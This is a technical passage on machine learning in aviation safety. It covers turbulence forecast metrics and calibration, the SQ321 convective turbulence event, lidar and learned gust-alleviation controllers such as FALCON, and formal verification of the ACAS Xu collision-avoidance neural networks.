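Even a good model's turbulence warnings are mostly false alarms, because rough air is rare. In the United Airlines data, 99.6 percent of measurements fell in the lowest band of EDR, and Sharman and colleagues concluded that moderate or worse turbulence fills at most 1 percent of the upper air.

In a hypothetical forecast, 100 of 10,000 grid cells are turbulent. The model catches 85 percent of the turbulent cells and gives false alarms in 20 percent of the smooth ones.

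| | Turbulent | Smooth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 85 | 1,980 | 2,065 |
| No warning | 15 | 7,920 | 7,935 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of turbulent cells that the model catches, here 85 percent. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, here 85 out of 2,065, or about 4 percent. Accuracy is the share of all cells that the model gets right, here 80 percent. A program that always predicted smooth air would be 99 percent accurate but catch no turbulence, so SkyPath's figure of "over 90%" means little without recall and precision.

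The model in the table is still useful, because a cell with a warning is about 22 times as likely to be turbulent as one without. But for half of its warnings to be right at the same recall, it would have to give false alarms in less than 0.9 percent of smooth cells, down from 20 percent.

Published scores can hide this problem, because researchers often test on equal numbers of rough and smooth cases. Gökdeniz and Ülkü's XGBoost model detected 86.6 percent of moderate-to-severe turbulence cases, and 15 percent of its warnings were false. Those figures imply false alarms in about 15 percent of the smooth cases. If the model had the same detection and false-alarm rates where only 1 percent of cases were turbulent, about 95 percent of its warnings would be false.

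Precision also depends on how the data were sampled. Moderate and severe turbulence made up 6.5 percent of the Chinese automatic records, partly because the equipment sends continuous data for five minutes after it detects a bump and otherwise reports only every 20 minutes. The model in the table would reach 23 percent precision on data with that mix, even though its skill would be the same. Sharman and colleagues avoided the false-alarm ratio because it depends heavily on how many pilots report smooth air. They scored recall separately for rough and smooth reports, and penalized diagnostics that predicted turbulence in too much of the airspace.

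A forecast is calibrated when its probabilities match how often turbulence occurs, so that turbulence occurs on about 10 percent of the occasions when the forecast gives a 10 percent chance. A model trained on equal numbers of rough and smooth cases overstates the chance of turbulence wherever rough air is less common than smooth air. If turbulence fills 1 percent of the air, the odds from such a model must be divided by 99. A forecast of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes a probability of about 8 percent. AUC doesn't reveal the error, because it depends only on how the model ranks the cases.

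An overall score can also hide large regional differences. Kaluza and colleagues found that one version of the Ellrod index had the best overall skill at separating rough from smooth air, but it placed the main turbulent areas over the northern storm tracks too far north. Precision and recall varied widely from place to place. Rosette and colleagues got their AUC of 0.95 in an area of Brazil six degrees across, so the score doesn't show how well their model would work over the Amazon or the Atlantic. Developers need to test on regions and years left out of training, and publish the results for each separately.

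### When the weather or its model changes

Turbulence itself may be changing. *Clear Air Turbulence and Aviation Operations* summarises a 2023 study by Prosser and colleagues, who found a large increase in clear-air turbulence between 1979 and 2020 at about 39,000 feet in the middle latitudes, especially over the North Atlantic and the continental United States. They inferred the increase from conditions in ERA5 that favour turbulence, not from aircraft measurements. The EDR archive that Kaluza and colleagues used covers less than eight years, which is too short to confirm a trend over four decades. Climate models project further increases, though their size depends on the model and the emissions scenario.

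If the turbulent share of the air rose from 1 to 1.5 percent and nothing else changed, the precision of the model in the table would rise from about 4 to 6 percent, but its predicted probabilities would become too low. The more serious risk is that turbulence moves to new places or starts to arise from combinations of conditions that were rare in the training data.

A new route can change the turbulence a model has to predict more than decades of warming would. Kaluza and colleagues found relatively little turbulence over much of North America and more over the winter storm tracks and on tropical routes across the Atlantic and Pacific. A model trained over the United States and used over the Pacific would have to predict more turbulence, with different causes. In Aircraft IT, SkyPath promotes its forecasts as especially valuable on uncommon routes, at very high altitudes and in the early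 morning, when aircraft send few reports. The shortage of reports also leaves little to check the forecasts against.

The underlying weather model can change too. Warning thresholds for the Ellrod index have differed significantly from one weather model to another, and the Richardson number (Ri) shows why. If a finer grid reveals shear twice as strong in the same air, Ri falls to a quarter of its old value. Air with an Ri of 8 would then have an Ri of 2, which is below the threshold of 2.165 that suited ERA5, and would trigger a warning. Developers can run the old and new versions side by side, then refit the thresholds or retrain before switching over.

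### A storm cloud over Myanmar

Clear-air forecasts leave out the kind of turbulence that struck Singapore Airlines flight SQ321 in May 2024. Analysts at first blamed clear-air turbulence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Final report reveals truth behind deadly Singapore Airlines flight SQ321 turbulence*, and *Clear Air Turbulence and Aviation Operations* lists the flight as an example of it. The official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *B777-300ER, 9V-SWM Turbulence Event over Myanmar* (2026), concluded that clear-air turbulence "was not a factor". The turbulence was convective, caused by rising air in and around a storm cloud. The investigators counted 79 people injured, 56 of them seriously, while IATA's account gives 144 injured.

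The crew's weather map correctly showed no clear-air turbulence over Myanmar. At 07:40 Universal Time, the top of the cloud was at about 27,500 feet, almost 10,000 feet below the aircraft's cruising height of 37,000 feet. By 07:50 it had reached about 40,000 feet. If it grew at a steady rate, it passed the aircraft's altitude less than two minutes before the turbulence began at 07:49. The manufacturer estimated that the air was rising at up to 9,000 feet per minute.

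Predicting turbulence from a fast-growing cloud differs from predicting clear-air turbulence. Wind shear near a jet stream can favour turbulence for hours, but the cloud over Myanmar grew within ten minutes, less than the interval between two GTGN updates. Forecasting such a cloud requires frequent satellite images and a way to recognise rapid growth.

Sharman and colleagues separated clear-air turbulence from convective turbulence by discarding pilot reports within 50 kilometres and 40 minutes of a lightning strike. But a young cloud may not have produced lightning yet, and pilots can't always identify the cause of turbulence. SQ321's crew saw no cloud nearby before or after the encounter, so a report from them could easily have entered a data set as clear-air turbulence.

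Convective turbulence has since injured crew on other flights. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes serious injuries to two flight attendants on a United Airlines flight over the Philippines in March 2025. AsiaOne's *SIA 2025 turbulence injuries highlight limits of storm cloud avoidance* (2026) reports that turbulence injured five cabin crew on another Singapore Airlines flight in November 2025, even though the aircraft had kept the recommended distance above storm clouds.

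### Seat belts, detours and blank displays

A missed warning hurts people who are out of their seats or not wearing belts. On SQ321, the captain switched on the seat-belt sign in the roughly 17 seconds between the first bumps and the violent drop. The vertical acceleration then fell from 1.35 g to −1.5 g in 0.6 seconds, enough to throw anyone without a belt towards the ceiling. *British man on turbulence-hit SIA Flight SQ321 died of cardiac arrest* (Yasmine, 2026) reports that a UK inquest attributed a passenger's death to a cardiac arrest caused by the turbulence.

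Those 17 seconds are a useful comparison for very short-range warnings. In *Machine Learning Enabled Turbulence Prediction Using Flight Data for Safety Analysis*, Emara, dos Santos and colleagues trained a model on recorded flight data to predict turbulence about 10 seconds ahead. That may be enough time for a seated passenger to fasten a seat belt, but hardly enough for a flight attendant to secure a trolley and sit down. All of the roughly 6,000 flights in their data had met turbulence, and they used only the minutes around each encounter, so the results don't show how often the model would raise a false alarm on a smooth flight.

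False alarms waste fuel when crews change altitude or route unnecessarily. If a seven-hour flight met turbulence and warnings in the proportions of the table, it would have about four minutes of rough air and 87 minutes of warnings. A captain who kept the seat-belt sign on during every warning would stop the meal service for nearly an hour and a half, and many passengers would probably begin to ignore the sign, even though a few of the warnings would be correct.

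Calibrated probabilities are useful because different actions call for different thresholds. An action is worth taking when the probability of turbulence is greater than the harm the action does divided by the harm it would prevent. If an encounter without belts is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary seat-belt sign, the sign should go on when the probability is above 2 percent. A detour that does a fifth as much harm as it would prevent needs a probability above 20 percent. The 8 percent forecast in the calibration example would justify the sign but not the detour.

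Over-reliance is harder to see, because a blank radar display or turbulence map looks the same whether the air is clear or the system has missed something. SQ321's pilots said that their weather radar showed nothing, and the cockpit recording supports their account. Four other aircraft in the area, using a different model of radar, detected storms and went around them. The radar's manufacturer found no evidence of a fault, but the investigators concluded that the radar had probably failed to show the storms, because it had missed visible storm clouds six days earlier without giving a fault message. They advised crews to compare the display with the view outside whenever possible.

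### Defences and their gaps

Singapore Airlines has since given its pilots measured EDR, a map layer that forecasts rapidly growing clouds, and SkyPath. Of these, the cloud layer best matches what happened over Myanmar. Air traffic control had received no turbulence reports from other aircraft near SQ321's position and altitude, so a map of recent EDR might well have been empty there. The airline also now reminds passengers to keep their belts fastened whenever they are seated, which helps even when forecasts are wrong.

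Ensembles are a more general defence, in which forecasters run several weather models, or one model from slightly different starting conditions, and count how many runs produce turbulence. Gökdeniz and Ülkü cite Storer and colleagues, who improved forecasts over Europe by combining several models and diagnostics. The spread between runs gives some idea of the uncertainty, but the runs can all miss the same feature, such as a cloud too small for any of their grids.

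Live reports correct a forecast quickly where traffic is dense, but over an ocean at night there may be none. According to the NTSB, a single pilot report can lead a forecaster to issue or cancel a hazard advisory, so reports are very valuable but can do harm if they give the wrong location.

After release, the developer can detect drift by continuing to compare forecasts with measured EDR by region, altitude and season. For severe turbulence, though, a real decline could go unnoticed for a long time, because with 50 severe encounters, a measured recall of 85 percent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

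Developers can run a physical baseline, such as Foudad and colleagues' extended Richardson number, alongside the learned model. This baseline has only one tuned parameter, so pilots' habits can have little influence on it. If the learned model stops outperforming the baseline in some region, the developer has a reason to retrain the model or use the formula there. The comparison can't reveal errors in the weather data that both use, and a formula for wind shear can't detect a growing storm cloud.

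## Sensing gusts ahead and steering against them

A false alarm from a turbulence forecast wastes some fuel or delays a meal, and a pilot can ignore it. If a prediction moves the control surfaces directly, a false alarm can itself jolt the aircraft before any pilot could intervene.

### Gust load alleviation

A rising gust increases the angle at which air meets the wing (the angle of attack), so lift jumps and the wing bends upwards. Gust load alleviation uses the control surfaces to reduce that bending. *Gust Load Alleviation Research* (Fezans and Vrancken, 2024), an overview from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and its partners, explains that gusts often determine how strong the main parts of a wing must be. Long, slender wings tend to make the problem worse. If engineers could count on lower gust loads, they could build a lighter wing.

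In existing systems, conventional software uses feedback to move surfaces such as the ailerons and shed lift. Feedback corrects its own mistakes, but it can't start until the gust has arrived. Feedforward control starts earlier because it uses a measurement of the wind ahead.

DLR's feedforward controller receives the wind profile as 46 numbers, 35 of which describe air the aircraft hasn't reached yet. It runs 80 times a second, so the preview lasts 0.44 seconds, or about 110 metres for an airliner flying at 250 metres per second. In a simulated 350-foot gust, the controller lowers the nose slightly before the gust arrives, then raises it, and moves the ailerons mostly upwards as the gust reaches the wing. It has 350 tuned parameters, more than twice as many as the small Brazilian turbulence network. But engineers tuned them before flight and the controller is linear, so its response is much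 easier to analyse than the network's.

In *Lidar-Based Gust Load Alleviation*, Wallace and Fezans (2023) simulated a controller intended to cut peak wing bending on a long-range aircraft by 10 percent. It met this target everywhere except at the wing tip, where the greatest loads come from gusts only 30 feet long, which the sensor barely detects. Peak bending fell by 17 to 18 percent near the wing root, but twisting increased slightly in the middle of the wing.

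### What a false measurement would do

These designs sense gusts with a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and analyses the light that dust or air molecules scatter back. In a Doppler lidar, the change in the light's frequency gives the air's speed along the beam. Gust loads come mainly from vertical wind, and a beam pointing almost straight ahead measures very little of it.

AWIATOR, a European project, flew such a lidar on an Airbus A340 in 2006. It measured the air 50 to 100 metres ahead in four directions, each about 10 degrees above or below the flight path and 10 degrees to one side. Each beam registers only sin 10°, or 17 percent, of the vertical wind. Combining all four gives a vertical error of

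σ(vertical) = σ(beam) / (2 sin 10°) ≈ 2.9 × σ(beam)

Typical beam noise of 1.5 metres per second therefore produced a vertical error of 4.3 metres per second. At an airspeed of 250 metres per second, this false updraught looks like a one-degree change in angle of attack. A controller that acted on it would push the nose down in smooth air, and feedback would correct the movement only after the passengers had felt it.

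*Aeronautics lidar revisited* (Vrancken, Bizet and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough formula for the variance of a lidar measurement. The variance grows with the square of the distance, so looking twice as far ahead doubles the typical error. It shrinks as the lidar averages over a longer stretch of air, but longer averaging also blurs out the short gusts that matter at the wing tip.

Engineers processed the A340 data after the measurements and never connected the lidar to a load alleviation function in flight. Vrancken and colleagues planned another flight, on a Cessna Citation in early 2025, to measure wind along a single beam. DLR's *Intelligent load control saves fuel and protects the environment* describes plans to fly load control on DLR's lidar-equipped ISTAR research aircraft. DLR's *Bringing the next generation of aircraft into the skies more quickly* (2026) describes a ground test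 stand that can test up to three control surfaces at once under simulated gusts.

### MITRE's two-minute warning

Lidar sensing is easier in one respect when it is used only to warn the crew, because it can be slower. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, is developing a lidar to give pilots two to five minutes' notice of clear-air turbulence. According to MITRE's *Reducing the Impact of Turbulence* (February 2026), the team planned outdoor tests for 2026 and flight tests for 2027.

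Earlier lidars had too short a range for this. A Doppler lidar from Boeing and the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) had an average range of 17.5 kilometres, but this fell below 10 kilometres at 40,000 feet, where few dust particles scatter the light. An aircraft cruising at 265 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in 38 seconds. Approval was also uncertain. RTCA's *Airborne LIDAR for Clear Air Turbulence Detection* (2020) recounts that when JAXA and Mitsubishi asked the FAA in 2018 how to get their prototype approved, no specific regulations existed.

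MITRE's design measures how much the lidar beam spreads. Turbulence mixes air of slightly different temperatures, which bends light unevenly and widens the beam. *Detecting clear-air turbulence via beam broadening in a Rayleigh-scattering lidar system* (Miller, Lum and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the returning photons in an inner disc and a surrounding ring. In rough air, a larger share lands in the ring. The two counts can retain about 65 percent of the information in a full image of the spot. Conventional statistics then convert the counts to a probability for each value of EDR.

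In simulation, the system detected moderate turbulence about 32 kilometres ahead, or two minutes of flight, after collecting light for 40 seconds. DLR's load controller, by contrast, needs a new wind profile ten times a second.

The conversion to EDR requires an assumed value for the air's buoyancy frequency, N. Beam spread reveals fluctuations in refractive index, whose strength is proportional to EDR² × N². Miller and colleagues set N at 0.02 per second, a value for the stratosphere. If N were really 0.01, the same spread would correspond to twice the EDR, so the system would tend to report 0.15 when the true EDR was 0.30. The formula also doesn't hold in convection, so the method can't be used in growing storm clouds like the one that struck SQ321. MITRE is working on those separately, with satellite alerts every five minutes.

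The laboratory evidence is limited. Miller and colleagues tested how much light the air returned over a 4.25-metre path, but not whether the detector could recognise turbulence. They emphasise that the measured chance of a detection per pulse, 9.18 in a million, nearly equals the predicted chance of scattering, 9.13 in a million. This match is weak support for the model because the prediction is for a single photon scattering in any direction, while each pulse contains a huge number of photons and most of the scattered light misses the lens.

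### FALCON in the wind tunnel

FALCON (Fourier Adaptive Learning and Control), from Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, uses sensors on the wing instead of sensing the air ahead. It learns a model of how turbulence develops from their readings, then uses the model to choose flap movements. The researchers mounted a wing with eight pressure sensors and an airspeed probe in a Caltech wind tunnel, behind a large cylinder with a plate attached that made the flow highly irregular. According to Caltech, the system could stabilise itself after about nine minutes of learning.

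In simplified form, the learned model is

y(t + 1) ≈ W φ(h(t))

where h(t) is the recent history of measurements and flap positions, φ represents that history as sines and cosines, and y(t + 1) is the next measurement. The program fits the weights W as data arrive. Most of the energy in turbulence is at low frequencies, so relatively few waves describe much of the motion, and fewer weights need less data.

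The program controls the flaps with model predictive control. At each step, it uses the model to predict the results of possible sequences of flap movements over a short period, and picks the one that should keep the wing steadiest. It makes only the first movement, then measures again and repeats the calculation.

In *FALCON*, Lale, Renn and colleagues (2024) compared their model-based controller with two alternatives. One was PID control, the industry's standard feedback method, which adds terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change to the simple correction K(r − y). The other was model-free reinforcement learning, which learns actions directly without predicting the flow. They report that FALCON outperformed the existing methods and needed about a tenth as much data as the model-free ones. However, errors in the model's predictions carry through to the flap command,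 a weakness that *Deep learning reduces sensor requirements for gust rejection* points out in model-based controllers generally.

An earlier experiment in the same tunnel shows how hard the task was for those alternatives. Renn and Gharib (2022), in *Machine learning for flow-informed aerodynamic control in turbulent wind conditions*, tried to hold a similar wing's lift at zero. These results are for PID and model-free learning, not FALCON:

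| Controller | Variation in lift (millinewtons) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 305 ± 20 | |
| PID | 264 ± 6 | −13% |
| Learned, no memory | 266 ± 79 | −13% |
| Learned, with memory | 176 ± 11 | −42% |
| Learned, with memory, lift sensor only | 191 ± 20 | −37% |
| Learned, with memory, pressure sensors only | 199 ± 33 | −35% |

Most of the improvement came from memory, because a single set of readings doesn't show how the surrounding flow is changing. The comparison somewhat favours learning, since the researchers tuned the PID controller by hand and gave it only the lift measurement. But the learned controller with memory still did much better when limited to the same measurement. Each learned controller took about 150 minutes to train, so FALCON's nine minutes was a clear advance.

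### How robust is it?

Caltech's announcement contrasts FALCON with methods that need retraining for each new wind condition, and Lale and colleagues say FALCON adapts to changing flow. However, co-author Anima Anandkumar said in Tech Briefs' *AI Helps UAVs Predict Oncoming Turbulence* that the work was "limited to a fixed turbulent flow". The experiment is therefore evidence that FALCON learns quickly within one very irregular wake, but not that it is robust to unfamiliar turbulence.

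An airliner covers 135 kilometres in nine minutes and crosses a 350-foot gust in less than a second. If the gust is unlike anything the model has learned, the model won't be able to learn from it in time to help. Anandkumar says the frequencies in the flow build up before extreme turbulence, which the model can use to make predictions. A single gust in otherwise smooth air might arrive without that buildup.

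A later drone study, *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), provides some evidence on unfamiliar wind. It trained controllers in simulated wind of varying realism and tested them across the different types. The worst crash rate in one sweep of wind speeds was 14 percent, which is below the study's 20 percent threshold but far too high for any aircraft carrying people. The learned controllers never reached the thrust limit in 6,750 test flights, so they had spare thrust even when they crashed, and the study doesn't show how they would behave at that limit.

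Actuator limits matter more on an airliner. An aileron that could move 40 degrees per second would move only 1.5 degrees in the 0.037 seconds a 30-foot gust takes to pass. Fezans and Vrancken found that shorter gusts made it harder to reduce loads without reaching the actuators' rate limits. Small flap movements also could probably not have cancelled the updraught that SQ321 met over Myanmar, which by estimate was strong enough to change the angle of attack by about ten degrees. Caltech's announcement nevertheless suggests that automatic sensing and control could avoid disasters like SQ321.

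Limits on the flap's movement can also corrupt the learning. If the program records the angle it commanded rather than the one the flap reached, it fits its model to flap angles that did not occur.

Renn and Gharib trained some controllers without pressure sensors and others without the lift sensor from the start, so their results don't show whether a controller can survive a sensor failure. A controller that has learned to use a pressure sensor may do much worse if the sensor sticks in flight, and one that is still learning may treat the false reading as a change in the air and adapt to it.

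Even with working sensors, an update can make a controller worse. Renn and Gharib saw performance drop suddenly after some updates, most often when the controller had only the lift measurement. The wing shook for a while in the wind tunnel, and training continued. If a controller were still learning in flight, the same drop could come in the middle of a gust, with the aircraft relying on a version nobody had tested.

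One remedy is to limit which parts of the controller can change in flight. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) describes a Caltech drone whose neural network was trained beforehand and stayed fixed in flight. The onboard program updated only a few coefficients that scaled the network's outputs, and a damping term pulled them back towards their normal values. The drone flew in wind of up to 12.1 metres per second. The method has a mathematical guarantee of stability under stated assumptions.

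*Differentiable Physics-Informed Adaptive Koopman Control for Stable Flight under Unknown Disturbances* (2025) is closer to FALCON because it combines an adapting model with look-ahead control. Its controller was tested on a real drone hovering with a hanging load in fan gusts of up to 6 metres per second. The typical height error was about 1 centimetre, compared with 18 centimetres for a fixed model. Much of that improvement came from learning the weight of the load, which is easier to predict than a gust. Anandkumar said in December 2024 that drone tests of FALCON itself would follow soon.

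### From a one-metre wing to an airliner

Renn and Gharib's wing was one metre long and was tested in air moving at about 7 metres per second. It could move only up and down, and its lift varied by about 31 grams of force. An airliner also pitches, rolls and yaws, its wings flex, and its controller has to account for fuel burn and changes in speed. Renn and Gharib did not expect their trained controllers to work in other flow conditions or on other wing shapes.

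A designer could limit a learned controller to small corrections. Conventional software would calculate the main command, and a separate limiter would let the learned controller add at most, say, 2 degrees of aileron. If each degree changed the bending at the wing root by 1 percent of the design load, a steady error by the learned controller could add no more than 2 percent. This bound would hold even with an unfamiliar gust, a broken sensor or a bad update, provided that learning could not alter the limiter.

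The limit must cover frequency as well as size. If the learned part swung the aileron back and forth at the natural bending frequency of a lightly damped wing, the bending could build up to 1/(2ζ) times its steady value, where ζ is the damping ratio. With ζ = 0.05, the bending would grow tenfold, and the 2 percent would become 20 percent. DLR's controller has fixed filters on its elevator and aileron commands, which restrict the frequencies at which it can act.

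A tight limit also reduces the benefit, and it can't protect the aircraft when the controller fails to send a command. If the lidar fails, the ride only gets rougher on a wing strong enough for every design gust, but a lighter wing that depends on feedforward control could be overloaded. Vrancken (2024) therefore argues that engineers must convince the authorities that the method works before they build lighter structures.

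## Collision-avoidance neural networks and proof before flight

Researchers have used collision-avoidance programs to find out how much they can prove about a neural network before it flies. These programs suit the purpose because a few numbers, such as distance, direction and speed, describe most of an encounter between two aircraft, and the program only has to choose among a handful of manoeuvres. A controller for a wing in turbulent air is harder to check in advance because the wing can meet more kinds of flow than anyone could list.

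### A table of scores

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises crews to climb or descend, mostly in the last minute before a possible collision. It is conventional software made of many if-then rules, and it assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line and that pilots will respond to an advisory after five seconds. Those assumptions failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when two aircraft collided. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction and descended too. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the aircraft would not have collided if TCAS had detected this and reversed the second crew's advisory.

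Its successor, ACAS X, treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. Engineers specify the possible states, the available advisories, the probability of each next state and the penalty for each outcome. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the state consists of the altitude difference, both vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The probabilities allow for pilots who respond slowly and for random accelerations by the other aircraft, known as the intruder. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Alerts and reversals carry small penalties to discourage needless alarms.

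A computer then solves the problem backwards from the moment of possible collision, a method called dynamic programming. The score of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of reaching state s′ a second later, and the last term is the lowest score available there. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10. One second before the aircraft meet, doing nothing leads to a collision half the time and climbing leads to one a tenth of the time. Doing nothing scores 500 and climbing scores 10 + 100 = 110. The computer stores both scores, then uses 110 as the cost of arriving in that state when it works out the scores for a second earlier. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

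In flight, the program looks up the scores once a second and picks the advisory with the lowest score. Because its sensors are imprecise, it averages each advisory's score over several possible states, weighted by probability. Some results look odd at first. In a simplified example, the best choice in the last five seconds is to issue no advisory, because no manoeuvre could help by then.

According to MGHPCC's public web page *ACAS X*, the system uses machine learning. The computer calculates the system's table from probabilities and costs that engineers chose, so the table is not a trained model in the usual sense. Data played a larger part in the testing. Engineers fitted the simulated encounters to nine months of US radar tracks, as Katz, Moss and colleagues describe in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

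ACAS Xa has completed the full approval process, with published standards and FAA requirements for manufacturers. It has no authority over the controls, so the pilots fly the manoeuvre, though procedures require them to put the advisory ahead of a controller's instruction.

### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, has a much larger table. Besides issuing vertical advisories, it can advise a remote pilot to turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second), or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The turning logic depends on seven variables, each of which multiplies the number of states: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

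Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, began with a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Downsampling it by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, which still took more than 2 gigabytes. Modern hardware could hold that, but certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, so the team wanted a version under 120 megabytes for existing equipment.

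They trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. The later design has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 units, and outputs five scores. The networks have 13,305 parameters each and about 600,000 in all, about a thousandth as many numbers as the table. At four bytes per parameter, they take up 2.4 megabytes.

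The best two scores in a state are often close together, so a small error can change the advice. With ordinary training, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen then penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, which increased the figure to between 90 and 94 percent. In simulation, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, probably because it varies smoothly between the table's grid points.

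These networks are research prototypes trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table. The standardised system uses a table instead of the networks, so a fault in the networks is not evidence of a fault in ACAS Xu, and a proof about the networks does not certify ACAS Xu.

### Checking every input at once

Simulations cover only the encounters that someone runs. Formal verification also covers all the values in between, but it needs a precise statement of what the network should do. One property that researchers checked says that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. It applies to the network for aircraft at the same altitude with no previous alert, and in numbers it reads:

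| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 250 to 400 feet |
| Bearing | 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left |
| Relative heading | Within 0.005 radians of directly opposite |
| Own speed | 100 to 400 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 400 feet per second |

The property requires "strong right" to have the lowest of the five scores. A solver searches these ranges for a counterexample, which is any set of inputs for which another advisory scores as low or lower. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the ranges.

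The networks' hidden units make this search hard. Each one is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes y = max(0, x). This function has two straight pieces, y = 0 when x is negative and y = x otherwise. Once every unit's piece is fixed, the whole network reduces to one linear function, and a standard method can settle the question quickly. But each unit has two possible pieces, so n units give 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network.

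Most of these cases can't occur. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two units, each either active or inactive, which gives four cases. But x and −x can't both be positive or both be negative, so only two cases are possible when x isn't zero. If the property concerns only inputs from 1 to 5, only one is possible.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver that takes advantage of this. It starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into a unit's two cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often shows that only one of the unit's cases is possible. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

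The team checked ten properties on the 45 networks:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
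| Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 1 each | Proved | 56 hours |
| Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
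| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The last failure was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain it. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks favour repeating their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and the fault was in the property being checked.

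Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It monitored the rounding error, but Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee a correct answer, even when a proof succeeds.

### One answer or a whole encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". Each is an open-loop property because it concerns a single output from a network. In flight, the system produces a new output every second, and each turn changes its next inputs. A proof that the aircraft stays clear has to cover the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the motion of both aircraft.

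In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues calculated the regions in which each advisory would be safe, then used Reluplex to look for unsafe advice. They found thousands of counterexamples in networks trained on a simplified policy.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop for the 45 networks. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. These assumptions make the system's task easier, and they mean that any failure comes from the system itself rather than from the sensors or the pilot.

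Their method also works backwards. They divide all near-collisions into about 1.27 million small groups by position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the altitude difference was changing. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and run the networks on rounded inputs to check whether they would have given the advisory that led there. They repeat this second by second. If every path reaches a point with no possible earlier state, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a path reaches back to a distance of more than ten nautical miles, where the system is not yet active, they replay it with the original networks.

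The search found real failures within about a minute. In one, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but still ended up within 500 feet of it. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. These bearings are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input scale.

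Random simulation would probably have missed many such cases. When the altitude difference was changing, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions, or about one in 21 million. All of these near-collisions involved aircraft flying slower than 350 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

When the intruder could fly at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the system safe only for aircraft using it at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and only with rounded inputs. They tested the networks but not the table the networks were compressed from, so the study doesn't show how much of the problem came from compression. Slower aircraft might have done no better with the table if it had the same range.

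Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop safety for HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early ACAS Xu, even with an intruder that turns. Their proof is consistent with the later failures because it fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. At those speeds, Bak and Tran's method also proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, again with rounded inputs, in about a minute. The failures Bak and Tran describe mostly involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder.

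### Storing the network's mistakes

Another approach leaves the network's mistakes in place and stores corrections for them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks on every grid point of a collision-avoidance table. Wherever the network's advisory differed from the table's, they stored that point and the correct advisory in a smaller table. In use, the program rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and checks the smaller table for it. If the point is there, the program uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network.

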